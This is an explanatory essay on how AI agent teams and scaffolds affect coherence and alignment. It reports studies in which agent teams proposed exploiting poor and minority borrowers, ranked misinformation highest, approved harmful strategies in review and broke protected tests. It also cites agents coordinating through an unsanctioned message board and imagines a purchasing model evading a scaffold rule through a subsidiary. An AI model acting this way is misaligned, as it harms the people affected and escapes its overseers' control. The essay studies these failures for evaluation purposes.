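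In one task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%. Its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities that extend their loans and pay late fees. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target these groups and proposed financial-health programmes instead. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes, offering them automatic refinancing, and keeping documents ready for regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the team averaged 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

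Across the ten consultancy tasks, the team scored 2.92 points lower on ethics than the single agent on the graders' seven-point scale. Refusals explain part of the gap, because they received very high ethics scores and the single agent refused more often. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points, about 78% of the original.

They also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from a team. The instructions told them to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so that cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the single agent's proposals an average of 0.72 and the team's 0.38. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, so the gap does not depend on the AI graders alone. However, human and AI scores correlated only moderately (0.57), and a single crowdworker rated each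 proposal, so the study didn't measure how well people agree with each other.

### How a team loses its ethical limits

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two main causes. One is that dividing the task gives each agent only a narrow subtask. The agent tends to consider only that subtask, and any constraint missing from its instructions is lost. In the loan task, agents prepared financial projections or searched the web without considering who would be harmed. A single agent, which had the whole request in its prompt, almost always discussed the ethics.

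The news task has a striking example. One agent wrote documentation stating that the program should minimize misinformation. Another wrote the ranking code, which gave each article the score

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest scores at the top. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. The formula would make sense for a list of articles awaiting review by moderators, so the coding agent may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. In that case the failure began as an ordinary coordination error, but the effect on readers would be the same.

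The other cause is that objections had no effect. Some agents in the consultancy raised ethical concerns by email. Their colleagues ignored the concerns, carried on with their own subtasks and sometimes stopped writing to the agents who had objected. Other agents added a paragraph on compliance and left the harmful plan in place. Shen and colleagues think that training models to be helpful contributes to this, since an agent tends to accommodate a colleague's request much as it would a user's.

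Review did not reliably stop this. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests.

For the valve team, the equivalent would be a quote agent that is never given the safety-audit rule, or a critic whose warning reaches the order writer as an ordinary email. A developer can copy the rule into every subtask and give the critic a veto that the ordering software enforces. A tester can check a running team by searching each agent's instructions for the rule. The tester can also follow each objection through the log to see whether the output changed and whether the agent that objected kept receiving messages.

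These remedies fit the causes that Shen and colleagues describe, but nobody has shown that they close the gap. The paper's introduction mentions experiments in which simple review failed to close it, but the paper doesn't report the results. The causes come from reading transcripts. A direct test would add the missing constraints to the subtasks and measure how much the ethics score rises.

### Newer models and other companies' models

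The researchers repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically evaluated for safety as an agent. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
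| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

On the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap between the single agent and the team nearly disappeared, as did the team's business advantage. On the news task, the new model raised both ethics scores by about 0.21, so the gap didn't change. A better model can therefore produce a better-behaved team, but a developer can't infer this from tests of the model alone. The averages also hide occasional proposals with very low ethics scores, which Opus 4.5 teams still produced in the consultancy tasks about a car factory and an election.

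Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1, but the results for OpenAI's models were weak. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in a team, so there was little for the team to make worse. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails or put them in the wrong format, and the single agent did better on business than the team. The researchers also graded the GPT models against OpenAI's own published rules and found a difference between teams and single agents in only some scenarios, including the bank loans. It is unclear how closely OpenAI trains its models to follow those rules. The study shows that teams can be less aligned than their members, but gives no reason to expect this of every model.

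### The effect of group size

In the software tasks, Opus 4.1 teams of two, four and eight agents had ethics scores of about 0.75 to 0.85, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent. For the consultancy, Shen and colleagues sampled 90 teams of 3 to 16 agents with different structures and found that structure mattered little and that the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much more.

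Group size matters more in a simpler setting. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly picked agents each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and knows nothing about the rest of the group. The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes.

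Nearly all groups settled on a single word, but not always the one a lone agent would have chosen. Some groups strengthened a preference their members already had. Others developed a preference although their members began neutral, or reversed the one their members had. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". Flint and colleagues call such cases collective misalignment, meaning that the group departs from its members' own preferences, not from human values.

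A group can develop a preference when its members respond unequally to what they remember. Suppose agents start out neutral between words A and B. After meeting a partner who used A, an agent uses A 95% of the time, but after meeting one who used B, it uses B only 85% of the time. If half the partners used A in one round, the share of A in the next will be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.55, and it will keep rising for a while.

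In a small group, a few lucky early choices can outweigh this drift. In a large one they average out, so the outcome becomes predictable. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African" when they started, but their groups increasingly settled on "African":

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 100 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 100 |

A tester who ran a few groups of three would see each word win about half the time and could easily miss the bias. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Agents that choose between two words are far simpler than a purchasing team, so these thresholds don't carry over to real products. The sensible precaution is to test a team at the size it will have in use.

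That requires knowing which agents can influence each other, and the developer's diagram may not show every connection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation had coordinated through an unsanctioned shared message board. Any file, database or ticket that one agent can write and another can read is a possible channel, so the scaffold should log those as well as official messages.

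## Judging whether the coherence comes from the model or the scaffold

When Anthropic tried to rescue its loss-making shop, it changed the models, the tools and the instructions together, so nobody can tell how much each one helped. To separate these effects, a tester has to vary the model and the scaffold independently. The standard method is a crossed design, in which every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks.

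### The crossed design

1. Choose at least two models and two scaffolds. One scaffold should be the simplest loop that can finish the job, because a comparison of two elaborate products does not show what either adds to the model.
2. Run every combination on the same tasks, with the same information, time limit and budget. If one scaffold also supplies facts that the other lacks, the test measures the value of the facts too.
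3. Rerun every combination with nothing changed. The gap between reruns shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.
4. Score the results with tests that the agents could not see.
5. Calculate each effect by subtraction, and find the margin of error by resampling whole tasks. Ten runs of one task say less about other work than one run of each of ten tasks.

With enough data, the tester can fit a formula to the scores:

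score = average + model + scaffold + interaction + task difficulty + run-to-run variation

The interaction is the gain or loss from pairing a particular model with a particular scaffold, beyond their separate effects. When the interaction is large, the scaffold's contribution varies between models, so no single number describes it.

### Jain's experiment

In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), Naresh Jain, founder of the software-testing company Specmatic, describes a small experiment of this kind. Each agent had to build a web service that searches for products, calls a separate ordering service and publishes one result to a message queue. All the agents received a detailed brief, and half also received what Jain calls a behavioral harness.

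The harness combined guides, which steer an agent before it acts, with sensors, which check the result and report back. The distinction comes from Birgitta Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026). Jain's guides were formal specifications of the service's interfaces, with examples, and his sensors were tests the agent could run as it worked. After each run, Jain accepted the service only if it passed all 178 tests in a separate set.

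| Model | Accepted without the harness | Accepted with the harness | Effect of the harness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | +70 |
| GPT-6 Sol, a frontier model | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Sol's advantage (points) | +70 | 0 | |

The harness adds 70 points to the other model's score and none to Sol's, so the interaction, which is the difference between these effects, is 70 points. The average effect of 35 points matches neither model's. Sol's lead also depends on the harness, falling from 70 points without it to zero with it.

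With the harness, a Sol run used about 10.5 times as many tokens, took nearly three times as long and cost $2.68 instead of $0.41, with no change in the result. A Luna run with the harness cost $0.27, a third less than a Sol run without it.

*Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), an AI agent's summary of the experiment, reports that each of Luna's rejected services passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. Typical faults were a wrong status code when an order timed out and a program that looked for its access key under the wrong name. Luna could evidently do the task, because it succeeded three times unaided, but not reliably. The harness made it more consistent from run to run.

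### What ten runs establish

If the harness made no difference to Luna, results as uneven as 3 out of 10 without it and 10 out of 10 with it would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The improvement is therefore very probably real, but its size is uncertain because Luna's true success rate without the harness could be anywhere from 7% to 65% (95% interval).

The results for Sol establish less. Even if Sol succeeded only 80% of the time without the harness, it would have an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The harness might therefore prevent a failure in one run out of five without the experiment showing it. *Harnesses pay where models vary* recommends dropping continuous checks when a model passes ten out of ten. That is reasonable for a prototype, but a failure rate that could be 20% is far too high for the valve buyer.

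All 40 runs also used the same task, which had an unusually detailed brief. More runs of that task would give more precise success rates but would not show whether the pattern holds for other tasks.

It is also unclear which part of the harness helped Luna, because the agents with the harness had tests to run as well as specifications and examples that the others never saw. A third group with the specifications but no tests would separate the two effects. A fourth group could run the tests once, at the end. According to the same summary, Jain recommends this for models like Sol but has not yet measured it.

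The Sol runs "without" the harness still used Codex, which is itself a mature scaffold. The experiment therefore tested what the harness's specifications and tests add to Codex, not how the model performs on its own.

### Small differences between finished scaffolds

Several larger studies replaced one complete scaffold with another. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether a company's model works better in that company's own scaffold. It compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's scaffolds with deepagents, a neutral one, running 80 private tasks twice in each combination of model and scaffold.

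In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds and, unlike most researchers, reran all seven to measure chance variation. Their comparisons included mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line.

| Scaffolds compared | Model | Tasks | Difference in success (points) | Interval |
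|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's minus deepagents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| OpenAI's minus deepagents | GPT-5.5 | 80 | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |
| Goose minus OpenCode | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50 | −2 | −12 to +8 |
| Goose minus OpenCode | MiniMax M2.5 | 50 | −8 | −18 to 0 |
| Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Average of four models | Up to 445 | +0.2 | −0.9 to +1.2 |
| Claude Code minus OpenCode | Qwen3.8-27B | Up to 445 | +7.9 | +4.8 to +10.9 |

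The last two intervals are at the 90% level and the others at 95%. Only the bottom row shows a clear difference. There, OpenCode's deficit was associated with responses that were cut off at a length limit, which OpenCode does not continue. The fifth row is the best evidence that scaffolds can be interchangeable on average, because its interval includes only very small differences. The intervals in the first four rows include differences of several points.

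Liu and Han also counted flips, which are tasks that passed in one of two runs and failed in the other. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median flip rate was 13% both when the scaffold changed and when the same scaffold was run again. With so few tasks, a comparison would miss a real difference of a dozen points about half the time. Even with 445 tasks, it would miss a 5-point difference one time in five.

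An average across tasks can hide scaffold effects that cancel out. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scaffold did 9 points worse than deepagents on repairs to existing software and 24 points better on short contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and only 19 of the tasks were contest problems, so the result needs a fresh test. It still gives buyers good reason to test scaffolds on their own kind of work.

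*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the model and the scaffold each affect success. Three models each attempted 642 software tasks in three scaffolds. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in success, differences between models for 2.7% and differences between scaffolds for 0.3%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated model and scaffold effects by fitting a formula to scores from many benchmarks. The range of estimated effects was 5.2 times as large for eight models as for four scaffolds.

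### Cost and the manner of failure

Scaffolds differ more clearly in how many tokens they use. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models. This ratio may be unreliable, because Goose's total works out to only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which seems too low for an agent that resends its growing history at every step. Vats and Golev list differences in how the scaffolds count tokens among the likely causes of the gap.

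Such errors are easy to make. Arjmandi had to withdraw the cost figures in an earlier version of the study because the software had counted some stored tokens twice for one scaffold and once for the others. In the corrected estimate, deepagents cost 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the companies' own scaffolds, although gaps in the Anthropic records mean it could be the cheaper option with Opus. In Liu and Han's data, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another.

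The scaffold can also determine how a system fails. In Vats and Golev's tests, agents in OpenHands-SDK accepted a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of 100 trials, while agents in Goose and OpenCode never did so in 200 trials. The pattern was the same for both models. Success rates alone would give a buyer little reason to prefer one of the three scaffolds, but an unnoticed wrong answer usually does more harm than an agent that stops and reports that it is stuck.

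### Why other studies report large spreads

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven scaffolds with three models and concluded that success varied substantially between scaffolds. *Doc2Harness* (2026) puts the spread at 27.4 points between scaffolds and 29.4 between models. However, every scaffold in such a test needs an adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark and submits its answer. Liu and Han point out that one scaffold in the study scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, a difference of 54 points, or about twice the spread between scaffolds.

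*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, scored 25.9 in Goose and 65.1 in OpenCode, a gap of 39.2 points. When the published scores are averaged over the other nine models, six of the scaffolds fall between 66.3 and 67.6, and Nanobot falls to 63.0. The large spread between scaffolds therefore comes mostly from one weak model and, to a lesser extent, one weak scaffold.

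The gap between the best and worst scores also exaggerates the differences between scaffolds, because it compares the luckiest and unluckiest results. If seven scaffolds were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst scores would still be 5.4 points apart on average.

Most of these results are consistent with each other, given what each study changed. Mature coding scaffolds all give the model a loop, a command line and access to files, so replacing one with another makes little difference to a capable model. This doesn't show that a model could repair software without a scaffold. The effects are larger when a scaffold supplies something the alternative lacks, such as tests written for the task, or when a model cannot use the tools it receives, as may have happened with Qwen.

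Extra scaffold features can also do harm. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of successive coding requests, in mini-SWE-agent and in three fuller scaffolds. Of the twelve intervals for the difference between a fuller scaffold and mini-SWE-agent, five lay entirely below zero, favouring mini-SWE-agent, and none lay entirely above it. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent broke protected tests in 26% of chains in mini-SWE-agent and in 36% to 62% in the fuller scaffolds. Each combination ran only once, but the results don't support the idea that a fuller scaffold helps an agent stay coherent over a series of requests.

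### Measuring coherence directly

These studies mostly measure whether a system succeeds, which is only indirect evidence of coherence. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses "coherence" to mean roughly goal consistency. It lists how to divide credit between model and scaffold among the field's open measurement problems. Testers can address this problem with a crossed design if they measure coherence instead of success rate.

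**Agreement between runs.** The tester can repeat each task and count how often two runs lead to the same decision. If the valve buyer picks supplier A in seven runs and B in three, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of runs agree, or 53%. The tester should compare decisions as well as passes and failures, because two runs may fail in different ways.

Some existing data come close to this measure. In Arjmandi's tests with Opus 4.8, the two runs had different outcomes on 12 of 78 tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 10 of 78 in deepagents. With GPT-5.5, the counts were 11 of 77 in OpenAI's scaffold and 7 of 77 in deepagents. The differences between scaffolds are too small to show that either kind makes a model more repeatable.

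*scBench-Long* (2026), a set of 21 biology tasks, shows why agreement between runs should be reported with a success rate. GPT-5.4 ran each task three times in each of two scaffolds. In Codex, it solved one task at least once and failed all three runs of the other 20. In Pi, it solved six tasks, each in only one run. The agent looks far more consistent in Codex, mainly because it failed nearly every task there.

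A tester can measure **goal retention after an interruption** by stopping the system at a random point, restarting it and checking the finished work against the original goal. If a system that buys valves meets every requirement in 90 of 100 uninterrupted runs and 72 of 100 interrupted ones, it has kept 80% of its uninterrupted success rate. The tester should also count repeated actions, such as a second order for the same valves, and include some interruptions in which a person changes the goal.

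To measure exploitability, a tester can play the broker, offering swaps in varying order and wording and recording the largest sure loss he can cause within a fixed number of offers. He should search actively for weaknesses, as attackers did with the chess and Go programs, because random offers may miss them. He should also test the whole product, since the scaffold may block trades that its model would accept.

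The table shows invented results for the valve buyer with two models and two scaffolds.

| Measure | Old model, simple loop | Old model, full scaffold | New model, simple loop | New model, full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs that agree (%) | 55 | 90 | 85 | 92 |
| Performance kept after a restart (%) | 5 | 95 | 5 | 96 |
| Loss to the broker per round, signed contracts | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
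| Loss to the broker per round, new orders | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Here the scaffold determines whether the system survives a restart, because the simple loop saves nothing with either model. On new orders, only a better model helps. The full scaffold raises agreement between runs by 35 points with the old model and 7 with the new one, so its effect depends on the model. A developer who averaged the rows into one coherence score couldn't tell from it what to improve.

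### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

The new model's smaller gain in that example reflects a common expectation. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tested the same models without a scaffold and in several scaffolds, on tasks that require reasoning over long texts. The last column shows the share of each model's errors that its best scaffold removed.

| Model | No scaffold (%) | Best scaffold (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) |
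|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5 | 42.5 | 33 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 25 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 68 | 8 | 20 |

The strongest model gained the fewest points, but it also had the least room to improve. Scaffolding removed a larger share of its errors than of Gemini's. Gemini gained less than half as much as GLM from almost the same starting point. Picking the best scaffold for each model after seeing the results inflates all the gains. The wrong scaffold could also lower a model's score, as when OpenCode reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's from 44% to zero on one type of task.

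micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, looked at 13 models that the finance-software company Ramp had tested both in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic one. Weaker models tended to lose more in the generic scaffold. GPT-6 Luna fell by 9.8 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 rose by 3.4. But general ability explained only about 30% of the variation, and a trend this strong would appear by chance about 5% of the time. Two models of nearly equal ability, GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder, lost 9.8 and 0.8 points.

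Weaker models may not always benefit more from complex scaffolds. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that gains from these scaffolds generally shrank as models improved, but not smoothly for DeepSeek's models. It suggests that a model may need some minimum ability to use a complex scaffold at all. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which tried seven scaffolds on one software task, also reports that its smallest model did not fit the usual expectation that weaker models need more elaborate support.

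The judgment also depends on which limitation the scaffold compensates for. Arjmandi describes an experiment by Lewis in which a scaffold shortened old tool results as the context filled up. This roughly doubled a measure of success when the context window was small but had almost no effect when it was large. A bigger window therefore made that part of the scaffold unnecessary, whether or not the model's reasoning improved. Similarly, Anthropic's developers found that Opus 4.5 no longer needed context resets.

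### Training a model inside its scaffold

Developers can also deliberately move a scaffold's procedures into the model. They run the model in the scaffold, then either train it on the successful runs or reward it for succeeding. The model learns when to plan, take notes or run tests, so it no longer needs an instruction at each step.

A model's test result may depend on the scaffold used in its training. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and others in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another. Models without this training varied far less between scaffolds. A company that trains its model this way and tests it only in the same scaffold could mistake a good fit to that scaffold for general ability.

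A tester should therefore try the trained model in scaffolds it was not trained in. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) studied the effect of the scaffold by testing its trained models on one benchmark in three scaffolds besides the benchmark's own loop. Two of the three did not readily accept the benchmark's custom tools, so the paper described each tool in a file and had the model call it through the command line. This complicates the comparison, because a lower score could come from the new scaffold or from the unfamiliar way of calling tools.

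### Gwern's argument

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen gave a general reason to expect models to take over such work. Some people had proposed keeping AI safe by building only tools that answer questions and leave every action to a person. Gwern argued that learned agents would outperform these tools. An agent learns from the results of its actions, and it can learn in the same way how to direct its own thinking, including what information to look up, how long to work on a problem and when to use outside memory or software. In an assembled system, a developer has to fix many of these choices in advance.

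For example, the valve buyer's developer might write a rule to check each supplier's stock once a day. A trained agent could learn to check volatile suppliers every hour and stable ones once a week, and with enough feedback its timing should become better than the rule's. The same applies to breaking up a task, choosing what to write down and deciding when to ask a colleague for help. These are the parts of a scaffold that a better model is most likely to replace.

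However, an agent may get little feedback to learn from. If serious purchasing mistakes happen once in 10,000 orders, the agent will rarely see the consequences of skipping a check, but a developer can write a rule requiring that check before the first mistake occurs. A written rule is also easier to inspect and change than a habit stored in a network's weights.

Even if the argument is right, a model may still need a scaffold. Gwern counts the use of external memory and software among the things an agent can learn, so a better agent might use more tools and use them better. A model can learn when to take notes, but something outside it has to keep the notes after the context ends. It can learn to run a test suite, but the suite is useful as a verifier only if its results don't depend on the model. Similarly, a spending limit protects the company's money only if the model can't waive it.

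Training can also make the results of the crossed design misleading. If a developer writes a rule that makes an agent reread the delivery date before every order, then trains the model on the resulting runs, the model may learn to reread the date without the rule. Anyone who then runs the crossed test in a simple loop without the rule will attribute that consistency to the model, even though it originated in the scaffold.

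## What coherence arguments imply for whole systems

A coherence argument can show that certain choices waste money, but it has no effect on an agent unless something responds to the waste. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, names three possible responses: the agent could notice its own inconsistency and reform, its makers could correct it, or it could lose out to more coherent competitors. Grace works through only self-reform and says she has not thought through the other two, though she expects them to be similar.

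Each of these can affect a product and the model inside it quite differently:

| Route | Effect on the valve-buying product | Effect on the model inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reform | A nightly review finds three fees and no change of supplier, and adds a rule to a file | The weights stay the same, so the next call has the same cycle |
| Makers' choices | The developer writes a check in an afternoon | The model's maker retrains it only if enough customers notice the fault |
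| Competition | Buyers abandon a product that wastes money | Developers abandon the model only if its faults reach customers or raise costs |

Grace says self-reform requires "machinery for noticing their incoherence, caring about it, and making changes". The product has this machinery in its accounts, goal file and permission to write new rules, while the model has only the reasoning it can do within one call. If a prompt includes all three supplier comparisons, the model may detect the cycle, but the next call starts without that result unless the scaffold saved it.

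An AI's makers have a reason to intervene even when its own preferences are consistent. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays. Together they paid $2 more than they needed to. A company and its purchasing model can lose money in the same way, and the company can usually fix the mismatch in the scaffold.

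### Two ways to stop the broker

The purchasing model still prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and pays the broker 10 per swap. The earlier system stopped the broker by blocking cancellations. Suppose the company now wants to allow cancellations because it sometimes has good reasons to switch suppliers.

The developer could keep a ledger of every supplier the system has given up and block any swap that would buy one back. The broker's first two swaps, A for C and C for B, still succeed. The rule blocks the third, B for A, so the loss stops at 20. But the system is left with B, which the model ranks below its original supplier, A.

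Alternatively, someone could rank the suppliers once and store the ranking. The scaffold would then look up each offer in the ranking instead of having the model compare suppliers. Like a planner's fixed scores, a stored ranking rules out cycles, but any ranking of the three suppliers must reverse at least one of the model's three preferences.

| Safeguard | Contract after the broker's three offers | Total paid | Swap the model alone would make next |
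|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 30 | A for C |
| Ledger | B | 20 | B for A |
| Stored ranking A, B, C | A | 0 | A for C |
| Stored ranking C, A, B | C | 10 | C for B |
| Stored ranking B, C, A | B | 20 | B for A |

With a stored ranking, the system pays each fee to move to a higher-ranked supplier, so none of these payments is a sure loss. Every row uses the same model, which would still switch if the scaffold prompted it.

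The three rankings lead to three different suppliers, and coherence gives no reason to choose one over another. The developer could measure how firm each preference is. If the model picks C over A in 55% of runs and makes the other two choices in 95%, reversing the first preference changes the least. Grace guesses that reform usually works in a similar way. A creature that wavers between trading ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. But she doubts that there is one right way to correct inconsistent preferences. A firm preference can also be mistaken. If A's valves fail most often, the company should rank A last however strongly the model favours it, so someone who knows what the factory needs should decide.

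With a ledger, the company doesn't have to make this decision, but it can lose more money as the number of suppliers grows. If ten suppliers form a single cycle, the broker can collect nine fees before the ledger stops him. The ledger would also block a return to A even if A later halved its price. A stored ranking can go out of date in the same way, and somebody has to revise it.

### What buyers can reward

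When people predict that AI will become coherent, they most often have competition in mind as the cause. *Agency and Coherence*, an informal essay, imagines a population of self-copying agents with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Agents that never undo their own work reach useful situations more often than agents that go in circles, so they leave more copies. The pressure toward coherence grows once coherent agents are common, because they actively exploit incoherent ones, whereas in lifeless surroundings incoherent agents meet traps only by chance. The essay adds that most machine-learning models train alone, so they face milder pressure.

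A broker, however, deals with the product. If the product has a stored ranking, he can't profit from the cycle, whichever model is inside. Suppose two companies sell purchasing systems with the same stored ranking, but only one system's model has the supplier cycle. Both systems make the same decisions about these suppliers, so buyers never see which model is more coherent and can't reward it.

Random slips are different because catching them takes time and money. A comment on *Agency and Coherence* compares an agent that never errs and takes one unit of time per step with one that errs on 1% of steps but takes 0.99 units. If a single error is enough to lose, the faster agent wins whenever it makes none. Its chance of completing 68 steps without an error is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50.5%, so it wins more than half the time only on tasks of 68 steps or fewer. On this account, selection favours coherence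 mainly when tasks are long.

A scaffold that checks each step removes this dependence on length, because an error now costs one repeated step instead of the whole task. If an attempt takes time t, a check takes time c, the chance of an error is e, and the check catches every error, the average time per finished step is

(t + c) / (1 − e)

If checking takes no resources, the two agents in the comment tie at any task length, since 0.99/0.99 = 1. The table compares a careful model, which takes one unit per step and never errs, with an erratic one, which takes half a unit and errs on 10% of steps. Each check takes 0.1 units.

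| Steps in the task | Time for the careful model | Chance that the erratic model makes no error | Average time for the erratic model with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 35% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.5% | 33 |
| 200 | 200 | practically zero | 133 |

A buyer with a 50-step task needs the careful model if there are no checks, but with checks the erratic model does the same work in two-thirds of the time. Jain's cheap model is a real example, since it matched the frontier model for less money once it had the harness.

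Scaffolds therefore weaken the selection pressure on models, but some pressure remains through cost and speed. If the erratic model's error rate rose above 40%, retries would make it slower than the careful one. A customer who needs an answer within seconds may not be able to wait for retries. Customers may also use the same model in an ordinary chat window or in another developer's simple loop, where no ledger or ranking hides its inconsistencies. The added pressure depends on how many of them use it that way.

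When a scaffold uses a stored ranking of suppliers, it never asks the model to compare them, so the model's cyclic preferences among suppliers create no cost or speed pressure to fix them. Buyers' choices alone would probably remove models' random errors sooner than their inconsistent preferences. But ordinary training apparently also makes preferences more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models they tested rarely had cycles among randomly drawn outcomes, although customers had little reason to demand consistent preferences about things like asteroids and kayaks. Weaker selection by buyers therefore need not leave models incoherent.

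### Any behaviour fits some utility function

So far, this has taken for granted that going round in a circle is a loss. In 2018, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the mathematics does not require this. Take any agent, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action. Then define

u(h, a) = 1 if the agent in fact does a after h, and 0 otherwise

Even a robot that twitches at random perfectly maximizes some utility function. We therefore can't infer whether an agent has goals in the ordinary sense from the fact that it maximizes expected utility. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The airline hasn't swindled the traveller, because the traveller wanted the visit.

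Shah thinks people will probably build AI systems with goals, but he objects to deriving this from the theorems. An argument from coherence to danger also needs the premise that the agent cares about outcomes, which has to come from facts about how people build and train AI. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

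Grace replies that almost nothing is logically impossible, so what matters is how likely each kind of behaviour is. She also argues that coherence depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on what it does. Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. If the assistant wants its owner to have money and a good membership, but weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence.

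The purchasing system has the same ambiguity. With either the ledger or the stored ranking B, C, A, the system pays 20, ends with B and refuses to go further. The ranking makes B the system's first choice, but with the ledger the model still prefers A and may find a way back to it that the rule doesn't cover, such as letting the contract with B expire and signing up A under a subsidiary's name. Grace compares two couples in parked cars, one happy to sit there and the other unable to agree on the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably drive off eventually.

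A tester can check for conflict between a model and its scaffold by running them side by side and counting how often their outputs differ. If they differ often, the system's consistency depends on a rule in the scaffold that someone could remove.

We can easily supply Shah's missing premise for this product, because the goal file names an outcome. The company wants valves and money, and doesn't care how many contracts it goes through to get them. Paying 30 to end up where it began is therefore a real loss to the company, whatever function describes the model.

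Grace also thinks that becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed, because the agent stops working against itself. A company that rotates among three chief executives with different ideas may expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its core business the next. If one of them took over permanently, the company would go further in some direction, good or bad. She concludes only that coherence exerts a force of unknown strength. Many people still violate expected-utility theory in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, so the force has evidently not been overwhelming.

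### Avoiding losses without maximizing anything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes a different step. He argues that no theorem proves an agent must maximize expected utility or suffer avoidable losses, although people who worry about AI risk have often written that such theorems exist. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem specifies which preferences a utility function can represent and does not involve losses. Money-pump arguments do show losses, but they rest on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

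Thornley focuses on completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options. Someone offered a Fabergé egg or a long-lost wedding album may have no preference between them. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

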